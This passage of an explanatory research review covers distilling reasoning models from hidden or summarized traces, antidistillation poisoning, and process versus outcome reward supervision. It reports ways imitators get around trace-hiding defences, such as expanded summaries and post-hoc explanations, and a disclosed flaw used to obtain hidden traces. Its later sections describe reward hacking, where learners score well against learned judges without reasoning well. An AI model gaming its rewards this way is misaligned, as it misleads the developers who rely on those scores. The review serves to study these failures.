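Reinforcement learning can build on some correct steps, but those steps may not have to come from the teacher. In OpenAI's test, the student trained on exact traces still outperformed the one trained on summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning. Two other experiments seem to contradict this result. Javaheri and colleagues found almost no gap on their harder tests after reinforcement learning, and Kopiczko and colleagues trained agents that did at least as well with summaries as with full traces.

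### Expanded summaries before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues object that this is too early, because a serious imitator would go on to train the model with reinforcement learning.

For their main comparison they needed a teacher with visible traces, so they chose a 14B Qwen2.5 model already trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from another family. A third model summarized each of the teacher's traces, describing every step in words and keeping the key results but not the full derivations. A small, weak model, the expander, then expanded each summary into a full solution. Unlike an inversion model, the expander had no special training. They prompted it to write as if solving the problem for the first time, without changing any intermediate value.

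The students trained once on about 8,000 questions with one trace each, then trained on the same questions with GRPO on four GPUs. A second round repeated both stages with harder questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Stage | Training data | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | No traces | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
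| Round 1, after distillation | Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| | Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Round 1, after reinforcement learning | Full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| | Expanded summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Round 2, after reinforcement learning | Full traces | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| | Expanded summaries | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |

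Minerva Math here means the 5,000 competition problems that MATH500 comes from, not the science problems that Yue and colleagues used. On these two harder tests, the student with expanded summaries starts an average of 2.7 points behind the other student and has caught up by the end of the first round. Both students also beat reinforcement learning alone by more than 5 points.

The result depends on leaving out GSM8K, the easiest test. With GSM8K included, the gap only falls from 4.9 points to 3.8, and on GSM8K the student with expanded summaries did worse than one trained by reinforcement learning with no traces. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably focus on the harder tests because an imitator is most likely to want help with hard problems. But the pattern reverses in the second round, where the two students are level on GSM8K and the one with full traces leads by 2.6 points on Minerva Math.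 Minerva Math has 5,000 problems, so that lead is about three times the standard error from the choice of questions. The researchers acknowledge that a small gap emerges, so the experiment shows that expanded summaries provide most of the benefit of full traces, but not that the two are equivalent.

Two further experiments help explain where the benefit comes from. When the expander solved the problems itself, without summaries, its traces gave the student no lasting advantage on the harder tests, so the useful information came from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries helped at first, but after reinforcement learning the student did no better than one that had never seen them.

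Javaheri and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. They also obtained the hidden traces of the first two through a security flaw, which they disclosed to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the real traces averaged 29.1% with Claude's and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's, and students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well. The real-trace averages fell to 26.3% and 26.8% when the prompt didn't open a reasoning block for the student during distillation. Because this formatting choice changed the averages by 2 to 3 points, a gap of similar size between two kinds of trace is hard to interpret.

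The result also doesn't hold for every student model. Qwen2.5 models reached the same scores after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on full traces, expanded summaries or nothing. These models are known to improve even when the rewards have little to do with correctness, so they may be a poor test of what the traces add.

### Why a rough start can be enough

Imitation and outcome rewards favour different kinds of student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher uses two valid methods equally often. One student uses each method 35% of the time and makes mistakes in the other 30%. Another uses one method 98% of the time and the other method 1%, and makes mistakes in the last 1%. Training by imitation reduces the average of $-\log p$ over the teacher's choices, which is

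$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.35-\tfrac12\ln 0.35\approx 1.05,\qquad -\tfrac12\ln 0.98-\tfrac12\ln 0.01\approx 2.31$$

Under imitation, the student that is right 70% of the time therefore scores higher than the one that is right 99% of the time, because it covers both methods. An outcome reward reverses that ranking and doesn't penalize the more accurate student for neglecting a method.

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their models' accuracy on the first attempt more than distillation did, while distillation raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts. Combining the two worked best.

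For that purpose, the traces only have to make success common enough for practice to begin. If rough traces raise the success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from about 2% to 81%. Better traces that raise the success rate to 20% would only increase that chance to 97%.

A very simple model shows how long the disadvantage of a rough start might last. Let a learner have one adjustable number, $\theta$, and succeed with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, then

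$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

Having some kind of trace matters far more here than having the best one. Compared with a learner that starts at 20%, one that starts at 10% takes 1.3 times as long to reach 90%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 52 times as long.

In this model, the gap also widens before it closes. When the learner that started at 20% reaches 50%, the one that started at 10% is at 19%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 31. When the first learner reaches 90%, the second is at 80%. These numbers aren't predictions, because real students learn from thousands of problems at once and GRPO rescales the rewards. But they show that a gap after light training is compatible with a much smaller gap later. In OpenAI's experiment, the gap on ExploitBench grew during reinforcement learning.

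### Poisoned traces after reinforcement learning

If a rough start is enough, antidistillation sampling should also lose its effect once the student is trained further. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 0.5B Qwen2.5 student and then with Llama-3.2-3B. Low poisoning cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% of its original level, and mild poisoning cut it by 30%. The table shows average scores on the same three tests.

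| Traces | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |

For Qwen, poisoning the traces has no lasting effect. But the student does about as well with reinforcement learning alone, so even unpoisoned traces give almost no lasting benefit for the defence to protect.

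With Llama, the traces have lasting value, and the defence works. Low poisoning lowers the student's score by 1.4 points at first and by 5.6 after reinforcement learning, leaving it worse off than if it had never trained on the traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher, and argue that no provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. That loss is a good reason not to use this defence, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning defeats it. Their results with summaries better support the claim that defences fail after further training.

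### Agents that never train on the trace

Kopiczko and colleagues started with two student models that could already reason, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. Both do well on single questions but badly on long tasks, where an agent must repeatedly act and read the result. The researchers thought such a student might need to learn what to do more than how to think.

Reasoning models write their trace inside a marked block before they act. In the training examples, Kopiczko and colleagues left this block empty and followed it directly with the teacher's action, such as a piece of code. They gave the student the empty block as input and trained it only on the action, so it didn't learn to leave the block empty. At test time it filled the block with its own reasoning, and what it had learned about acting carried over.

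Training like this could damage abilities the student already has. To limit the drift, each update combined 17 of the teacher's task records with three responses that the student had written before training, to prompts on mathematics and general conversation. The quantity to reduce was

$$-\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)+\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\rm init}(\cdot\mid h_j)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_j)\big)$$

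Here $h$ is the text so far, $y$ is the teacher's next token, and $N_t$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of tokens from the teacher and from the old responses. The second term grows as the student's predictions on its old responses move away from those of the original model, $p_{\rm init}$. The old responses have to come from other kinds of task. When the researchers took them from AppWorld instead, the student trained on actions alone stayed at its original score of 7.3%, because the penalty preserved the behaviour that training was meant to change.

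Kopiczko and colleagues also tried adding a short summary of the teacher's reasoning, which they call a CoT-proxy, between the empty block and the action. On AppWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate everyday apps for a user, the summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the reasoning they replaced. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix reported faults in real software.

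| Teacher | Training data | 4B: AppWorld | 4B: SWE-bench | 32B: AppWorld | 32B: SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untouched student | 7.3 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Full traces and actions | 29.2 | 3.9 | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 17.9 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 34.5 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
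| GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 | 59.1 | 35.2 |

With the open teacher, summaries gave the highest average in every column, but their lead over full traces was statistically significant only for the 4B student on SWE-bench. GPT-5.6 Luna was a better teacher even with its reasoning hidden. However, its SWE-bench students had the advantage of training on 2,970 successful task records, compared with 250 records from the open teacher. Each of their SWE-bench scores also comes from a single run.

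About two-thirds of the 4B student's gain on AppWorld with Luna came from the actions alone. A provider can't hide the actions, because the agent has to perform them. But training on everything the user sees can backfire. When the researchers kept Luna's comments around its actions, the student trained without summaries scored only 5.6%.

The summaries helped because of their content. Shuffling them so that each appeared beside the wrong action removed most of the benefit on AppWorld and all of it on SWE-bench. But they didn't have to come from the hidden trace. When the 4B student was trained on explanations of each action that Qwen3.6-27B wrote afterwards, without access to the original reasoning, it scored 29.0% on AppWorld, about the same as with full traces. An imitator could ask for explanations like these even if the provider stopped showing summaries.

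Imitating a trace can also replace a student's own way of reasoning with the teacher's. After training on full traces, the 4B student's typical reasoning before an action shrank from 541 tokens to 70, close to the teacher's 66, and it usually opened with the teacher's phrase "The user wants". The students trained without full traces also wrote less but mostly kept their own wording. Their reasoning still helped them, since switching it off in the 32B student trained with summaries cut its SWE-bench score from 21.7% to 5.1%.

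### Comparing these results with OpenAI's

The most important difference is how each group used the summaries. 日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI's student as training on the summaries users see and doesn't mention expanding them. Javaheri and colleagues found that full traces gave a lasting benefit but raw summaries did not. Kopiczko and colleagues found that summaries worked badly when they replaced the trace inside the reasoning block. The 4B student then scored 23.4% on AppWorld, compared with 29.2% with full traces and 34.5% with the same summaries outside the block.

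Full traces beat summaries used in their place in all three experiments. The results that appear to conflict with this used summaries that had been expanded or put elsewhere. Other evidence suggests that expansion matters. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) rewrote fewer than 1,000 expert solutions as detailed reasoning in a style closer to the student's own, then trained the student to focus on the experts' methods. This raised pass@k by 10 to 25%, the kind of improvement reinforcement learning can build on. OpenAI could test the explanation directly by training a third student on expanded summaries.

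A comparison student trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher text would be just as useful. The scores reported for OpenAI's experiment include no such student, so we can't tell from them whether the summaries helped at all. The student trained on summaries gained almost all of its SEC-bench Pro score during reinforcement learning, and it might have scored nearly as high without the summaries.

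The amount of further training is harder to compare. Reports describe OpenAI's reinforcement learning only as light, and the tasks and models differ too much to tell from the number of questions or GPUs which students practised more. Javaheri and colleagues' second round doesn't isolate the effect of more practice either, because it also added more distillation. Scores taken throughout one long run would show whether OpenAI's gap eventually closes.

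The length of the reasoning is easier to assess. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces in Javaheri and colleagues' main experiment had a median length of 175 tokens, and the student could use up to 2,048 tokens per answer in their tests. A summary can keep most of the useful steps in a trace that short. OpenAI's student with full traces kept its lead only when it had a large token budget. Both experiments fit the view that exact traces help most when a student has room for long reasoning, though OpenAI's smallest budget was much larger than 2,048 tokens.

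Differences between domains remain mostly untested. Javaheri and colleagues studied only mathematics. They expect agents to be at least as exposed because agents show many intermediate outputs, and Kopiczko and colleagues' results with actions alone support this. SWE-bench is also closer to OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks than school mathematics is. But Kopiczko and colleagues did no reinforcement learning after distillation, so the students trained on full traces might have overtaken the others with further training.

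The strength of the student may matter too. Summaries beat full traces by 5.3 points on AppWorld and 11.2 on SWE-bench for the 4B student, but by only 2.0 and 0.6 for the 32B student. If that trend continued, a stronger student would learn more from full traces than from summaries, which could help explain OpenAI's result. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the larger one also had less room for text in both training and testing. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on students above 3B, so we can infer little from their results about the large models that providers worry about most.

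## What checking every step costs and buys

In experiments by OpenAI and by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Checking every step takes more work, but it can let a learner succeed in far fewer attempts.

Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right half the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the model can check only the answer, it must get all ten steps right in the same attempt, which takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ full attempts on average. If a reliable checker judges each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry that step until it is right. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole problem takes about 20 step attempts.

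With $T$ steps and a success rate of $p$ per step, the model attempts $T/p^T$ steps on average when it checks only answers and $T/p$ when it checks each step. The last column of the table gives the most effort one step check can take, as a multiple of the effort of writing a step, before checking steps takes more total effort than checking only answers. It assumes that checking answers takes no effort.

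| Success rate per step | Step attempts, checking answers | Step attempts, checking steps | Highest worthwhile price of a step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,240 | 20 | 511 |
| 90% | 28.7 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 11.1 | 10.1 | 0.09 |

So even a very expensive checker can be worth its price if the model often makes mistakes, and even a nearly free one may not be if the model rarely does. The length of the problem matters as much as the model's reliability. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can check only the final answer, it needs about 38,000 full attempts on average to solve a 100-step problem.

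Real models do better than this because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and because they improve as they train. A correct trace from a teacher would be better still, since it shows all ten steps at once.

### When full paths are worth buying

A developer who buys training data can compare the two kinds with a simple rule. Suppose that $m_A$ answers at a price of $c_A$ each, or $m_P$ full solution paths at $c_P$ each, would train a model to the same accuracy. The paths cost less in total when $m_Pc_P<m_Ac_A$, which is the same as

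$$\frac{c_P}{c_A}<\frac{m_A}{m_P}$$

Paths are therefore worth buying when a path costs less than the answers it replaces. If a path costs 20 times as much as an answer, paths would be well worth buying for Altabaa and colleagues' automata, where traces reduced the number of examples needed at least a hundredfold, but not for their threshold rules, where the reduction was about fivefold. The comparison should include the cost of training, which is higher for long paths. If no number of answers would be enough for the available training method, as with Kim and Suzuki's transformers on parity, only paths will work.

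A customer who pays for hidden tokens pays for the path but doesn't receive it. If the provider showed the trace at no extra charge, $c_P/c_A$ would be 1, and an imitator would want the trace if it reduced the number of examples even slightly. When the trace is hidden, the imitator has to get a path some other way, so the relevant price is that of trace inversion, step-by-step questions or human labour.

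### Similar answers, different working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. One version learned from final answers by training on attempts that reached the right one, as in STaR. Another learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. For each test question, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers took either the most common answer or one chosen with the help of a reward model, a model trained to score solutions.

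An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are right. To train it, human annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered problems where the model's working contained at least one mistake.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty working behind right answers |
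|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer error, but the model trained on final answers reached more of its right answers by faulty reasoning. In a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, it correctly calculated six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12. An automatic grader would accept that solution, but it would be no good for teaching a pupil.

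The figures for faulty working are imprecise because two raters often disagreed. The 19.8% ranges from 7.9%, if both raters had to find a mistake, to 31.7%, if one was enough. The corresponding range for the model trained on human solutions is 4.8% to 18.0%. The gap between the two models is more convincing in the rows with an outcome reward model, where it is proportionally larger.

By the break-even rule, answers were the better choice for anyone who cared only about final answers. They took one to four tokens of labelling per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution, and gave nearly the same accuracy from the same set of questions. Answers compare less well for a tutor or an auditor, who needs sound working.

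However, a reward model trained on answers can supply some of the missing supervision. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it just 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training the answer-only model to score well on this reward model, instead of just to get answers right, cut its rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

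### Eight hundred thousand step labels

OpenAI then collected far more step labels, on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Assuming half a minute per step, the labelling would have taken about 6,700 hours.

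Most of the labelling stopped at the first mistake, which kept the cost down and made the comparison between process and outcome supervision fairer. Both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well each reward model could choose among solutions that a separate model had already written. They didn't train that model with either kind of feedback. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, the process reward model's choice was right 78.2% of the time, the outcome reward model's 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for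 the outcome reward model.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many, drawn at random. The labellers for the process reward model mostly saw solutions that an earlier version of the model had rated highly despite their wrong final answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label 2.6 times as useful, so some of the process reward model's lead may come from better-chosen examples.

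They therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Given identical solutions, training on step labels beat training on outcome labels at every dataset size, even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels and could reject right answers with bad working. This is the better evidence for process supervision. It also suggests why Uesato and colleagues, who had fewer than 10,000 step labels, found so little difference in final answers. Lightman and colleagues' results imply that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision becomes the better method as the number of labels grows.

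*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this improvement over outcome supervision was worth about as much as eight times more training compute, and that the fine-tuning used roughly 0.001% of the pretraining compute. Nearly all of the cost was therefore human labour.

### Estimating step labels from answers

The obvious way to save that labour is to have a model produce the labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by a team from Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, does this with nothing more than an answer key. For each step of a solution, another model, the completer, starts from that point and finishes the solution $N$ times. If $c$ of the $N$ completions reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

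$$\text{soft label}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad \text{hard label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

The team used eight completions per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. If a solution has $K$ steps of similar length, $N$ completions per step add up to $N(K-1)/2$ times the length of the original. With eight completions, labelling a ten-step solution takes 36 times as much generation as writing it, and labelling a 100-step solution takes nearly 400 times as much. This was feasible for the short solutions of 2023, but labelling a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens this way would take far more computation.

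*AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps using less compute. It trains a verifier on final answers, uses it to estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and treats a sharp fall in that estimate as the first error. This requires no completions, but the labels depend on how good the verifier is.

*Math-Shepherd* compared its hard labels with hand labels for 160 arithmetic steps and found that those from four completions were 86% accurate. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a step is labelled good if any completion from it reaches the right answer. If the completer can recover from a bad step 5% of the time, the step gets a good label 19% of the time with four completions and 96% of the time with 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, but they still measure whether the completer can finish from a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct.

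The labels still improved accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.5% on MATH500 when the process reward model chose among 256 solutions, compared with 40.4% with an outcome reward model and 39.4% with a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with rewards for each step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward model judged only the outcome. Both reward models got their labels from the same answer key, so the extra accuracy came from using more computation to extract more information from it.

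The method is least useful on problems where a step checker would help most. In the ten-step problem, a completer no better than the original model finishes correctly from a good first step once in 512 tries. With eight completions, the method would label that good step bad 98% of the time.

### When outcomes are nearly as informative as steps

The *Math-Shepherd* result raises the question of whether a learner can work out from outcomes what step feedback would tell it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that it often can, at least with unlimited computation. In the paper's setting, the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts. Process supervision provides a reward for each step, while outcome supervision provides only the total for each attempt. Given only totals, the learner can look for a rule that assigns step rewards adding up to the observed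 totals, use it to fill in the missing rewards, and then apply any method that expects step rewards.

Whether this works depends on how well the data cover the behaviour that the learner wants to evaluate. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often that behaviour leads there, and $d^{\rm data}(s,a)$ how often the data do. The coverage coefficient is the worst ratio between them:

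$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\rm data}(s,a)}$$

With $T$ steps and a finite set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward rules, the filled-in rewards predict the total to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of attempts of order

$$\frac{T^3\,C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Learning from step rewards also requires a number of attempts that grows with $C$, so learning from outcome feedback is harder by at most a polynomial factor in $T$. That factor can still be large, since $T^3$ is 1,000 for ten steps and a billion for a thousand. Jia and colleagues think it might be possible to reduce this factor.

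Surprisingly, $C$ compares single steps rather than whole attempts. If many attempts pass through the same situation, each combining a different beginning with a different ending, their totals can all be right only if the errors on each side of that situation are nearly constant. This limits how much errors in the filled-in rewards can cancel, with one step rated too high and a later one too low.

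An easier version of the ten-step problem shows how much this helps. Suppose each step is a choice between two options, and the final score is the number of right choices. Random attempts choose correctly at each step half the time, so $C$ is only 2, although just one attempt in 1,024 gets everything right. The learner can find the better option at each step by comparing the average scores of the attempts that chose each one. With 100 random attempts, this finds all ten right options more than 99% of the time. With step feedback, one attempt would be enough, so outcomes are still less informative, but 100 attempts is manageable.

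In the original problem the answer is right only if every step is, so the coverage assumption fails. Perfect behaviour always gets all ten steps right, while random attempts do so once in 1,024 times. $C$ is therefore 1,024 and doubles with each additional step. Language models are prone to this difficulty because the situation at each step includes all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole attempts.

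Even with labels on every step of those random attempts, the learner would still need about a thousand of them, on average, to see one with all ten steps right. The checker in the example saves so many attempts because it intervenes while the model is working and lets the model continue from the last good step. Labels on finished attempts can do something similar only if the developer retrains the model between batches, so that each batch gets further than the last.

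### Which step rewards are safe to use

Jia and colleagues also explain how to turn completions like those in *Math-Shepherd* into step rewards. Let $V_t$ be the completer's chance of reaching the right answer after step $t$, which is what a soft label estimates. They prove that a learner can safely use the advantage as its reward. For text, where adding a step involves no outside chance, this is the change $V_t-V_{t-1}$. Over a whole solution the changes add up to

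$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_T-V_0$$

$V_T$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $V_0$ depends only on the question. Maximizing the sum is therefore the same as maximizing the chance of a right answer, even if the completer is poor.

Adding up the $V_t$ themselves doesn't have this property, and Jia and colleagues prove that it can lead to the wrong behaviour. For example, a model that finishes correctly in two steps, with values of 0.8 and 1, earns 1.8. It could earn 4 by writing five steps that each leave the chance of success at 0.8, without ever giving an answer.

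### When outcomes are exponentially worse

A learner that collects its own data doesn't have to rely on the coverage of someone else's dataset. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace $C$ with coverability, the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. Their algorithm learns from totals alone, and the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to coverability and polynomially with the number of steps. That number nearly matches what a standard algorithm needs when it sees step rewards. Their algorithm fits the step rewards and plans with them at the same time, because a learner that fits them first and plans afterwards may get stuck repeating attempts that teach it nothing.

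They also found problems where learning from outcome feedback takes exponentially more attempts. Each problem has only two steps, the learner knows in advance what every action leads to, and the rewards follow a simple formula with $d$ unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in $d$ even to get within 0.1 of the best possible score.

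An invented guessing game shows how much information a total score can hide. The learner guesses a code of 20 binary digits, and each guess is scored in two steps. The first step awards half a point multiplied by the share of digits that match. The second step raises the total to half a point if the guess is wrong, or adds half a point if it is exactly right. Every wrong guess therefore earns the same total. A learner who sees the first score can find the code in about 20 guesses by changing one digit at a time, while a learner who sees only the total needs about 500,000 on average.

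This doesn't contradict the algorithm's guarantee, because coverability is huge here. No dataset of reasonable size could cover a million possible codes. Earlier theory showed that a simple formula for the rewards could make up for poor coverage, but Chen and colleagues show that this can fail completely when the learner sees only totals.

Reasoning tasks lie between these cases. R1-Zero's base model already solved some competition problems, so its attempts included enough good behaviour for it to improve from feedback on its answers. The ten-step example is a better guide to problems that need several unlikely steps in a row.

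### What developers do in 2026

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also found that using a model as the judge inevitably led to reward hacking, in which the learner finds ways to score well without reasoning well. The current version of the *DeepSeek-R1* report extends the reward-hacking objection to outcome reward models and adds that retraining any such model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

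This is compatible with Lightman and colleagues' good results. They used a reward model to choose among finished solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model thousands of times for whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. *Math-Shepherd* had already reported a milder version of the problem. After the Mistral model was trained by reinforcement learning with step rewards, using the process reward model to choose among its solutions gave 41.1% on MATH500, below the 42.3% from a majority vote. The team thought the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

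In November 2025 DeepSeek partly returned to judging the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write proofs, which often have no numerical answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier scores the whole proof rather than each step, but the score depends on whether the steps are valid.

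A verifier trained only to predict the right score could report faults that didn't exist and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, which raised the quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also kept retraining the verifier as the proofs improved, and DeepSeek had complained about the resources such retraining takes. Mathematicians labelled the early data, but repeated automatic checks replaced them entirely in the last two rounds.

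The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Checking took a lot of computation. For each of the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews before revising any proof.

Most of the 2026 training experiments in mathematics described earlier still reward only final answers. Step judges are spreading to work where a right answer isn't enough or is hard to check. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step judge for models that look up documents as they reason, to check whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved text. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological lab protocols, and notes that benchmarks have shown the limits of learned step judges.

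Reward hacking is still the main worry. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step rewards help a model work out which part of an attempt to change, but warns against relying on a learned judge as the main reward, and uses a verifier to control when step feedback counts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned judges. Its model builds programs from operations with declared input and output types, so ordinary software can check every step without labels. These checks take little compute and are much harder to game, but a step can return the right type of value and still be wrong.
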